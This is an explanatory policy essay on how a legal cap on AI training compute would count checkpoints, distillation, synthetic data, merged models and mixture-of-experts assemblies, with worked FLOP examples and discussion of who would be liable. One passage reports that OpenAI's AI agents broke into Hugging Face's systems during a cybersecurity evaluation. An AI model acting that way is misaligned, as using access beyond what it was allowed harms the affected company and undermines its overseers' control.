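Developers save checkpoints throughout training. If a company builds a product from one saved halfway through a pretraining run, the product inherits only the first half of that run's compute, even if the run continued to the end.

Returning to a checkpoint after a fault works the same way. Xiaomi had to restart its runs several times, including for memory errors and once because the grader had become unreachable. Suppose a run fails at step 100 and the developer resumes from step 80. When the run reaches step 100 again, the weights reflect 100 steps of training, although the chips have run 120. A count based on chip-hours will therefore be higher than the lineage compute, and the difference should be traceable in the developer's logs.

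A company can also make many products from one base model. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes how DeepSeek built V3, R1-Zero and R1 from the same base. The lineage compute of each model includes all the compute used to train the base. Suppose a company trains a base with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and makes five products from it with 1 × 10²⁴ each. Every product has a lineage compute of 9 × 10²⁴, under a cap of 10²⁵, though the company has used 13 × 10²⁴ in all. Adding up the five lineages would give 45 × 10²⁴, because the base would be counted five times.

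Each product is lawful on its own under a cap on individual models, and that is the right result if they stay separate. A group of specialised models may still do much of what one larger model could. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to combine such models. DeepSeek first trained separate experts from the base model for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them all into a single model. The experts' weights don't enter the final model, so its lineage compute excludes their separate training, which is teacher compute.

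### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and had to decide which runs to stop. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and on 7 August it said it would slow the model's release. This might have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to holding back one of its models because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

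On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The restrictions thus depended on the kind of training, the purpose of the model and the relative size of the run, not on a set amount of compute.

The choice of reinforcement learning had more to do with what a model can do during training than with how capable it becomes afterwards. OpenAI had long considered its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs among its riskiest work, because they can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A model in ordinary pretraining only predicts text. A compute cap would count FLOPs from both kinds of training equally, so it would be poorly suited to limiting this danger.

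Distinguishing between kinds of training worked for OpenAI because the company was applying the distinction to itself. A company under a legal ban on reinforcement learning could get some of the same benefit by having its model generate many attempts and then using the successful ones for ordinary fine-tuning. The categories also overlap. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) presents a method in which a model learns by reinforcement from the large text collections normally used for pretraining. This would count as reinforcement learning under a definition based on the method, but as pretraining under one based on the data.

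OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, is less specific. It refers to a two-week pause in "certain frontier training", including some for Astra. Neither account identifies the runs or gives a size above which runs had to wait, so an outsider couldn't have checked whether the company kept to the pause.

The two-week pause had no effect on lineage compute, since the weights' training history stayed the same. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so by then a run's size alone didn't determine whether it could proceed.

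## Compute passed on through synthetic data and distillation

Lineage compute misses whatever a model gained from another model's output, including everything a student learned from its teacher. The two models can differ in size and design, and can belong to different companies. A cap on training compute therefore has to specify how much of the teacher's compute, if any, counts toward the student's total.

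### Text, reasoning traces and probabilities

The simplest method uses ordinary text. The student's developer gives the teacher a prompt, such as a web page to rewrite or a topic to explain, and the teacher generates a reply one token at a time. The developer filters the replies and trains the student to predict them, as it would with human writing. For each token, the teacher performs about two operations per parameter and the student about six.

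A teacher model uses compute to process its input as well as to generate its output. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a teacher to rewrite web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewritten versions 708, for a total of about 1,950 tokens per rewrite. Counting only the output tokens would miss 64 per cent of the teacher's operations. The shortfall is smaller if the teacher processes a document once and reuses the intermediate results for several rewrites.

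A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its answer. The developer gives the teacher problems with answers that a program or another model can check, has it attempt each problem several times, and discards the attempts that fail. The student then trains on the successful solutions. Traces are long, and the discarded attempts also use compute, as they do in reinforcement learning.

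In the third method, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. Both models read the same passage, and at each position the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the passage reads "The harbour was full of" and the next word is "boats". Ordinary training tells the student only that "boats" was right. A teacher might give "boats" 60 per cent and "ships" 25 per cent, which also tells the student that "ships" would have been a reasonable guess. Training then reduces this quantity:

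loss per token = − sum over all possible next tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The teacher generates no text in this method, but processing the text still takes two operations per parameter for each token. The developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them to train other students. A full record for 3 trillion tokens of text, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, would fill 600,000 terabytes, but developers can shrink it by keeping only the most likely tokens at each position. The method mainly suits a developer that holds the teacher's weights, because a company that sells access to a model need not reveal its full probabilities.

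### What a rule could charge to the student

A rule could charge the student for its own training, for the teacher's work in producing the data, and for the teacher's training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add up the same amounts to find the cost of distillation. With the usual approximations, their formula is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × student's parameters × student's tokens
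+ a × 2 × teacher's parameters × student's tokens
+ b × 6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's tokens

The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the compute used for the teacher's generation and training to count. The researchers wanted to describe a developer's compute budget, in which a teacher that already exists adds no training compute. A legislator has to choose values for the same two factors.

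For example, a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters (those used to process each token) might be trained on 15 trillion tokens. It then generates 3 trillion tokens, and a student model with 100 billion parameters trains on them once.

| Amount | FLOP per token × tokens | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's generation of the data | 2 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
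| Teacher's training | 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² | 90 × 10²⁴ | 97.8 × 10²⁴ |

Against a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the student uses 18 per cent of its allowance, 78 per cent, or nearly ten times the whole.

Generation takes more than three times as much compute as the student's training because the teacher is ten times larger. If the student trains on the data once, generation takes more compute than training whenever the teacher has over three times as many active parameters as the student. Four passes over the same text would raise the student's training to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than generation takes, and bring the total to 13.2 × 10²⁴, over the cap. If the developer instead discards half of the teacher's output, the teacher has to generate 6 trillion tokens, which alone takes 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

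### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested the probability-matching method on models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they trained six teachers of different sizes and distilled each into many students under fixed compute budgets. In another they kept the student the same and varied the teacher's size and training. They scored the models by cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Their fitted formula predicted the students' scores to within about 1 per cent.

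Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation from an existing teacher gave a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rose with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training did as well. When the compute budget also had to cover training the teacher, and the teacher had only one student, ordinary training always gave the better model. They recommend distillation only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses.

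This result means that if a cap sets b at 1, a developer with a single student gains nothing from building a teacher first and may as well train the model directly. If b is 0, the developer has an incentive to distil, because it can improve its student with compute that the cap does not count.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would not measure the student's benefit well, though. In the experiments, the teacher affected the student only through its own cross-entropy, so two teachers with equal cross-entropy produced equally good students even if one had needed far more compute to train. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student. The researchers' explanation is that a very capable teacher relies partly on patterns the student can't represent, at the expense of patterns the student could have learned.

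They also calculated how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between training the teacher, generating its output, and training the student. For a student of 10 billion parameters or more and a budget of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the best split was roughly equal. A rule that counted only the student's training would then cover about a third of the compute, and a rule that also counted generation would cover about two thirds. For a student below 3 billion parameters with the same budget, the developer should use almost all of the compute to generate the teacher's output and train the student.

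These splits are extrapolations, because training the study's largest model on its largest amount of data would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/250 of that budget. The study also covers only probability matching, and a model's score for predicting text is a weak indicator of how well it reasons.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In a test reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Fine-tuning took two or three passes through the examples. About 600,000 of them were reasoning traces that solved reasoning problems. To produce these, DeepSeek had its model attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts.

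One student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, on a single try. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model, which scored 47.0 per cent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, for smaller models in general, distillation worked better than the project's attempts at direct reinforcement learning.

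By the usual formulas, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the text that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Fine-tuning and generation together used about 0.03 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. The discarded attempts would add to this, but they would matter only if they outnumbered the successful ones by thousands to one.

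The teacher's training was on another scale. DeepSeek reported it in hours of work by H800 chips, as it had for the V3 model that supplied R1's base:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the V3 base model | about 2,783,000 |
| R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model | 101,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 |

Creating the data took less than 0.2 per cent of the total. By contrast, the data used to train the student in the previous example took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate. A rule that counts the compute used for generation therefore greatly affects synthetic pretraining data but has almost no effect on reasoning traces, which can transfer a valuable skill in a few billion tokens.

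DeepSeek's comparison does not contradict the finding that ordinary training outperforms distillation when all the compute used to produce the teacher is counted. DeepSeek did not give the 32-billion-parameter base model another 2.9 million GPU-hours of training. The experiment shows that distillation is an efficient use of compute for a developer that already has a teacher, but it leaves open how far direct reinforcement learning could have gone with the same resources.

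R1's own development also shows that lineage compute can leave out training done within the same company. DeepSeek ran a first round of reinforcement learning and had the resulting model write the reasoning examples. It then went back to the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on those examples, and began a second round. The first round contributed to R1 only through text, so R1's lineage compute excludes it. R1-Zero, which wrote examples for an earlier stage, is outside the lineage for the same reason.

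A developer could do this deliberately to stay under a cap. Suppose a company has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a base model with 100 billion parameters and wants to add 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, which would bring the total to 11 × 10²⁴. It applies the reinforcement learning to one copy, has that copy write 100 billion tokens of solutions, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on them. Generation adds 0.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning 0.06 × 10²⁴, so the second copy's total is 9.08 × 10²⁴, even if the rule counts generation. The first copy is still over the cap, so the manoeuvre works only if the cap exempts models that the company never releases.

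### Rewritten text for pretraining

Much of the 2026 work on synthetic pretraining data uses small generators to rewrite existing documents. The facts come largely from the documents, and the generator supplies new wording or a more useful format. R1's traces differ in that the teacher worked out the content itself.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared generators, prompts and source texts in runs that took from 8 GPU-days to more than 15 GPU-months. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters needed five to ten times as much GPU time as those with about 1 billion, and models trained on their text usually did worse. Prompt design mattered more than generator size. A rule that counts the compute used for generation would therefore often count more compute against the developer with the less useful data.

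Generation can also be the smaller part of the extra compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) addresses a shortage of human text. Its method, SynPro, uses reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter generator, which then produces new text from the available documents. The alternative is to train on the same documents repeatedly.

| Size of the pretrained model | Total cost compared with repetition | Share spent on training and running the generator | Pretraining alone compared with repetition |
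|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 5.0 times | 26.7% | 3.7 times |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.6 times | 19.2% | 2.1 times |

The last column follows from the other two. The new text made longer pretraining worthwhile, and the longer pretraining accounted for most of the additional compute. A rule that counted only the student's training would have included that compute without a special provision for synthetic data. The generator's share fell as the pretrained model grew, because the generator stayed the same size. Both models are tiny by commercial standards, so the shares at full scale could be quite different.

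### Who should carry the teacher's training

One option is to count all 90 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the teacher in the earlier example toward every student's total. This treats distillation like further training of the same weights, where each product's total includes all of its base model's compute. It also removes the advantage that Busbridge and colleagues found in using a teacher that has already been trained.

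Counting the teacher's training compute toward each student counts the same compute many times. With 40 students, the teacher's training would add 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to their combined total, although it used only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be a serious error in a limit on a company's or a country's total compute. It matters much less for a cap on individual models, because nobody adds the students' totals together.

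A bigger problem is that the full charge does not depend on how much the student learns from the teacher. A developer who continues training from a model's weights inherits everything in them, while a student can learn only what the teacher's output conveys. A company that had the teacher write a thousand sample replies for a customer-service model would be charged the same 90 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the company that took 3 trillion tokens. An exemption for small amounts of output would help, but it could also cover DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens.

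Teachers may also share a base model, like the experts that DeepSeek distilled into V4. A full count of the compute behind the student would have to include each training run only once, even if that run contributed by more than one route.

The second option is to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. The shares then add up to the compute the teacher used, and a developer planning a family of models might budget in the same way. But a student learns just as much when the teacher has other students. In the example, the student's training and the generation of its data leave room for 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the cap. If 41 students split the teacher's compute equally, each takes on just under that amount, so the student becomes lawful.

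Forty of the 41 students could be dummies. Fine-tuning a model of 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 40 of them would take about 0.01 per cent of the compute used to train the real student. A second problem is that the first student would be far over the cap when its developer trained it and would come under the cap only after the 41st was trained.

Dividing the teacher's training compute by tokens would make the dummies ineffective, but a student's total would then depend on how much the teacher writes for others, even if the student learns from the same text. If the teacher writes 30 trillion tokens in its lifetime, 3 trillion of them for this student, a tenth of the teacher's training compute, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counts toward the student's total and puts it well over the cap. If the teacher is also a popular chatbot that writes 300 trillion tokens, the student's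 share falls to 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its total to 8.7 × 10²⁴, which is under the cap.

The third option, which the European guidelines adopt for their reporting threshold, is to count none of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The student's developer then doesn't need to know how the teacher was trained. The argument for this option is stronger under a cap than under a reporting threshold, because if the cap applies to every model, each lawful teacher has stayed within it, and no single teacher can pass on more than a capped model has learned. The teacher in the example would have to have been trained before the cap took effect, in a country without one, or by a developer with an exemption.

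In those cases, a zero charge lets a student gain capability from compute that the cap doesn't count, which makes old or foreign models valuable as teachers. Lawful teachers can cause a similar problem if one student learns from several of them, or if each generation of models teaches the next. The finding that ordinary training eventually catches up with probability matching suggests that the gains from probability matching would level off over generations. Checked reasoning traces might do better, because selecting the correct attempts adds information that the teacher's raw output lacked. The experiments described here don't test how much capability could be gained over many generations.

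The case for counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total is therefore strong when the teacher itself exceeds the cap, and much weaker when it doesn't. Counting the compute used to generate the student's data is easier to justify in every case, because it was used directly to produce that data. If several students train on the same text, each student's total should include all the compute used to generate it, for the same reason that adding more students shouldn't reduce the amount counted for the teacher's training.

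### Teachers owned by other companies

A developer that buys text from another company's model knows how many tokens it received, but usually not how many active parameters the model has or how much compute its training took. A rule that counted the compute used to generate the text or to train the model would require the seller to disclose these figures or a regulator to set default values. If the default were 1 trillion active parameters, each billion tokens would add 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to the developer's total.

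AI companies accept, and sometimes encourage, distillation of their models by outside developers whose products don't compete with theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They object when competitors distill their models without permission, and in 2026 several publicly accused competitors of doing so.

OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own models. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar accusation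 in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

OpenAI has confirmed that it shares information on the problem through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Hindustan Times, people familiar with the matter said Anthropic and Google were too, but both companies declined to comment. On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent. It also said the Chinese company Z.ai had attempted distillation while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

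These claims and figures come from companies accusing their competitors. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies have themselves been widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. Anthropic calls distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method".

If the volumes are right, generating the exchanges took little compute. If each exchange was as long as the average example in DeepSeek's data and the teacher had 1 trillion active parameters, neither of which is public for Claude, writing 16 million replies would take about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and 28 million about 3 × 10²³, or 2 to 3 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. Counting this compute toward the student's total would rarely push the student over the limit. Counting the teacher's training compute could do so, but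 the student's developer would then have a strong incentive to hide its use of the teacher. The teacher's owner would hold most of the evidence and would benefit if a regulator ruled a competitor's model unlawful.

### Public data sets and web pages written by models

Public synthetic data raises fewer secrecy problems, because the publisher can state how much compute was used to generate it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that generating the FinePhrase data set took about 14,700 H100-hours. At the chip's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, that is at most 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, or half a per cent of the cap. Every developer that trained on FinePhrase could add this figure to its total, and very few would exceed the cap as a result.

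The earlier data set Rewire contains fewer tokens but took 24 times as much compute to generate, which implies about 350,000 GPU-hours and up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that size, it matters whether a rule counts the compute used to generate public data, which the European guidelines do not.

Web pages are harder to deal with because they rarely identify the model that wrote them. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the pages used to pretrain the V3 base model contained many answers from OpenAI models, and V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase came from ordinary web crawling.

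Suppose that models with 1 trillion active parameters wrote 5 per cent of a 15-trillion-token web collection. Generating that text would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15 per cent of the cap, but no developer could calculate the true figure for its own collection. Counting all the compute used to train those models would be absurd for web data, because a few stray pages from a large enough chatbot would put any new model trained on them over the cap.

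A workable rule has to exclude text that a developer picks up by accident but should count text that a developer collects because a strong model wrote it, for example from websites where people post chatbot answers. Under the reporting rule for cash deposits, a bank must add deposits together only if it knows that they belong to the same person. A compute rule could likewise count model-written text that the developer knew about or deliberately selected. DeepSeek's acknowledgement would then be evidence that it knew, which would discourage other developers from checking their data or publishing what they found.

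## Models assembled from separately trained parts

Distillation trains one model on text or probabilities produced by another. Developers can also combine the weights of several trained models directly. The combined model has more than one parent, so a formula that follows a single chain of weights does not give its total compute.

### Averaging weights

The simplest method is to average the models, weight by weight. For k models of the same design:

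merged weights = (weights of model 1 + … + weights of model k) / k

Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model, in which one particular weight is 0.50. The first company's training moves it to 0.60 and the other's moves it to 0.56, so the average is 0.58. A variant known as task arithmetic adds up the changes instead, which gives 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.66:

merged weights = base weights + sum over the models of (fine-tuned weights − base weights)

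Averaging five models takes about five operations per weight, while training on a single token takes about six. For models with 100 billion parameters, the averaging takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP in total.

Models to be merged normally need a shared starting point. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the weights at a given position don't correspond. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) point out in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that such models need an extra step to line up their units.

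*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging models trained on the same task can produce a more accurate model than any of them. The researchers fine-tuned an image model 72 times with different settings and tested the results on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The best single version got 80.38 per cent right, and the average of all 72 got 79.97. The researchers then started with the best version and added the others to the average one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on a separate set of images didn't fall. This average scored 81.03 per cent and needed no further training.

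If a developer averages the weights of several runs, they all become ancestors of the released model and count toward the cap, including runs the developer would otherwise have discarded. In the earlier example, the company released the best of ten reinforcement-learning runs, and that model's lineage compute was 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company instead releases the average of all ten, the lineage compute is 12.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over a cap of 10²⁵.

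Averaging works less well on models that learned different things. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged sets of eight models, with the models in each set fine-tuned from the same base, each on a different language task. With most methods, the merged model typically scored 10 to 25 per cent below the specialists on their own tasks. The losses varied widely between tasks. In one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at judging the tone of a sentence fell from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent, while accuracy on a pronoun test fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent.

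They also merged 25 random groups of eight from a public collection. In two thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent, and only one group stayed within 10 per cent of the originals. The losses depended mainly on which tasks were combined and hardly on the merging method, so a better method may not help much.

Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging could produce a better general model. They merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran 16 tests. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the individual versions, generally by less than 1 per cent. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the gains shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of models merged, so most of the gains come from the first few models. A developer who tried to get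 round a cap by averaging dozens of fine-tuned models would add a lot of compute for little improvement.

### Joining experts with a router

A mixture model avoids much of this damage because it keeps the specialists' weights side by side. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which compares tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture model, each layer has several feedforward parts, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

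Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built one from separately trained models. They made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and trained them on mathematics (201 billion tokens), code (210 billion) and Wikipedia (42 billion). They then put the feedforward parts of all three, and of the original, into one model and averaged everything else. For each token, the router picks the two experts with the highest scores:

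layer's output = g₁ × output of one expert + g₂ × output of the other

The shares g₁ and g₂ come from the router's scores and add up to 1. The router had not been trained with these experts, so the team trained the assembled model on another 80 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 0.5 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 1.8 × 10²² for the three experts. Copying the parts into one model takes almost no compute, but training them to work together took almost a quarter of the total.

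The assembled model averaged 47.9 across the team's tests. The original model scored 40.7, and an ordinary model that continued training on all the same data scored 44.5. Part of the advantage may come from size, since the assembled model uses about 11 billion parameters for each token and the ordinary model uses about 7 billion.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed the need for joint training so that organisations could contribute to a model without handing over their data. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then trains a new expert alongside the public model's feedforward part, which stays frozen along with the attention part. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen feedforward part, the experts also work with each other. Each owner also trains one row of the router, and the assembler only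 has to stack the rows.

Without that preparation, the assembled model averaged 38.8, barely above the 36.9 of the public model alone. The separate owners were only simulated, since one research team trained all the experts on data sets it had chosen to stand in for private ones.

### How much of the benefit of joint training survives

Shi and colleagues tried several ways of combining the public model with three experts, one each for mathematics, code and educational text. They also trained a mixture model on all the data together to measure what full access would achieve. The last column shows how much of the improvement from joint training each method recovers.

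| How the parts work together | Average score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 0% |
| Average of all weights | 39.6 | 18% |
| Separate models, each question sent to one | 40.8 | 27% |
| Separate models, predictions averaged | 43.4 | 45% |
| One mixture model, after light router training | 47.8 | 75% |
| Joint training on all the data | 51.5 | 100% |

The comparison puts the assembled model at a disadvantage, because joint training used about twice as much compute. With equal compute, and therefore half the data, joint training scored only 46.3. The team used 100 questions per subtask, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

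In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They started from a finished model with 7 billion parameters and trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. After assembly they trained only the router, on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The average score rose from 31.3 to 49.1. Retraining one model on everything, including a second round of pretraining on the new subjects, gave 50.5. Assembly achieved about 93 per cent of the gain from retraining overall, but on code it scored 49.9 against the retrained model's 59.6. The retrained model was also much smaller than the five-expert mixture, so the comparison favours assembly.

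In the same study, a plain average of specialists that had been through continued pretraining on their subjects scored 6.5, far below the model they all started from. Without that stage, the average scored 36.9. In practice, then, the specialists need a shared base, but their weights must also stay fairly close to it, or the developer must keep the experts separate in a mixture.

These experiments all used small models. They still undermine any cap that assumes a developer must train a strong model in one continuous run.

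### The likeness to a salvo

An assembled model is the closest computing counterpart to a group explosion. Suppose a company publishes a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten other companies each use 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train an expert from it. Each expert has a lineage compute of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is lawful under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If someone then joins all ten experts to the base, the training compute of the combined model is 41 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the cap.

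The companies can work at the same time in different countries. Morrison and colleagues describe training experts "in parallel, on different hardware, and on different timelines". The experts still need a common plan, as the explosive charges for a canal did. Canal engineers had to space their charges so that the craters would join. The experts have to start from the same base and, in FlexOlmo's design, train beside the same frozen part.

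The experiments don't show that experts this large would work together in one model. FlexOlmo's experts each trained on 5 per cent as many tokens as the base, while those in the example use more than half as much compute as the base. Larger experts may drift too far from one another to be combined.

Separately trained experts differ from canal charges in their timing. The charges have to explode almost together to move the same ground, so a window of seconds can group them. An expert's owner can store it for years before anyone adds it to a model, and the same expert can go into any number of models. A rule that grouped training runs by date would miss most of these combinations.

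The last step is also very hard to observe. A salvo passes the limit during the explosions, while the other country's instruments are running. An assembled model can pass a cap after all the training is over, when someone copies a few files on an ordinary server, so an inspector who monitors data centres could see every training run and still miss the breach.

### Counting shared ancestors once

A regulator who adds up the lineage compute of a merged model's parents counts the compute of their shared base once for each parent. Suppose the base took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each fine-tuned version took a further 0.8 × 10²⁴. The table gives the totals in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, in which the cap is 10.

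| Versions merged | Lineage of each | Sum of the lineages | Each run counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 10.4 |

Adding the lineages would prohibit all three mergers, although the first two models contain less training than the cap allows. Checking each parent separately would permit all three, including the one that exceeds the cap. The correct count is a sum over distinct runs:

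compute of a model = sum of the compute of every distinct training run among its ancestors

A run is an ancestor if its weights went into the model, either directly or through later runs and mergers. The model's history forms a graph, with an arrow from each run to whatever used its weights. The regulator starts at the finished model, follows every arrow backwards, and adds each run's compute only the first time the run appears. For a model with a single chain of ancestors, this gives the ordinary lineage compute. Any training after the merger, such as training the router, counts as another run in the sum.

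For the full version of FlexOlmo, the two ways of counting differ by a factor of about six. The base took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The experts trained on 400 billion tokens in all, which adds roughly 1.7 × 10²² FLOP if each counts as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters. The correct total, which counts each run once, is 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. Adding up eight separate lineages counts the base eight times and gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would put the model above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Commission normally treats a text model as general-purpose, while the correct total leaves it below. The Commission's guidelines don't specify which sum to use.

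Applying the rule takes care when two parts branch from different checkpoints of one pretraining run. If one expert starts from a checkpoint at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another from the end of the run at 7.2 × 10²⁴, the merged model's total includes the whole run once, or 7.2 × 10²⁴. If both start from the earlier checkpoint, the total includes only the first 5 × 10²⁴. The records therefore have to divide a run's compute at every checkpoint from which another run began.

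Developers can also give the parts unequal shares in a merger. Counting each part's compute in full is cruder than counting it in proportion to its share (10 per cent of the compute for a 10 per cent share, for example), but it is harder to manipulate, because a developer could choose the shares with the cap in mind. A part's share also doesn't measure how much the merged model gained from it. Task arithmetic even allows a negative share, which subtracts one model's changes to make the result forget a skill, and it would make no sense to subtract that model's compute from the total.

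Users of FlexOlmo can leave out an expert when they run the model. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks. A company could declare a model with three experts and supply four more as optional files. The count should include every expert the company supplies for use in the same model, because switching one on requires no further training.

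### Parts with different owners

Suppose four unrelated companies own the four fine-tuned versions in the table, a fifth published the base model, and a sixth merges everything. The training behind the merged model totals 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but no company has used more than 7.2 × 10²⁴, and the one that merged the parts has used almost no compute.

The answer under the European guidelines is unclear, because their one-third rule doesn't specify whether training the merged parts counts as part of the modification. Training the four versions took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 44 per cent of the base model's training compute. If that counts, the sixth company is the provider and must notify the Commission. If only the merging counts, the company's compute is far below a third, and possibly nobody has to notify the Commission. California's law has a similar gap, since its duties fall on developers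 that have themselves used the compute.

It is clearer who the provider is when the companies planned the model together. If a consortium has different organisations develop a model and then places it on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though in some cases it may be the consortium itself. A company that commissions all the parts and sells the result under its own name is also the provider.

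If the parts were trained without a plan to combine them, the assembler is the best party to hold responsible under a cap. The assembler chooses the parts and is the only one who can know the total compute before the model is assembled. A company that trained one expert can't know what someone else will join to it five years later, and making the company liable would punish it for a stranger's decision when its own work was lawful. The publisher of the base model is more closely connected to the result, especially if it designed the base so that outside experts would fit. But it doesn't control which experts others add, and its own model may be well under the cap.

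Making the assembler responsible has two weaknesses. First, the assembler can add up the runs only if each owner has published the compute and ancestry of its part, so the rules would also have to require owners to attach that record to the weights. Hitit and colleagues merged up to 12 public versions at a time, and a developer doing the same under a cap would need a record for each. Second, the assembler may be a student with a rented server, and a ban that anyone can break in an afternoon with public files is difficult to enforce. Once a large base and many compatible experts are public, a regulator can do little more than act against companies that sell or host the combined model.

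### Models used together without merging

A developer can also keep the models separate and combine them in an ensemble, where every model processes the same input and their predictions are averaged. The best ensemble that Wortsman and colleagues built from their image models scored 81.90 per cent, slightly above the merged model's 81.03 per cent. However, an ensemble of ten models uses ten times as much compute for each answer as the merged model.

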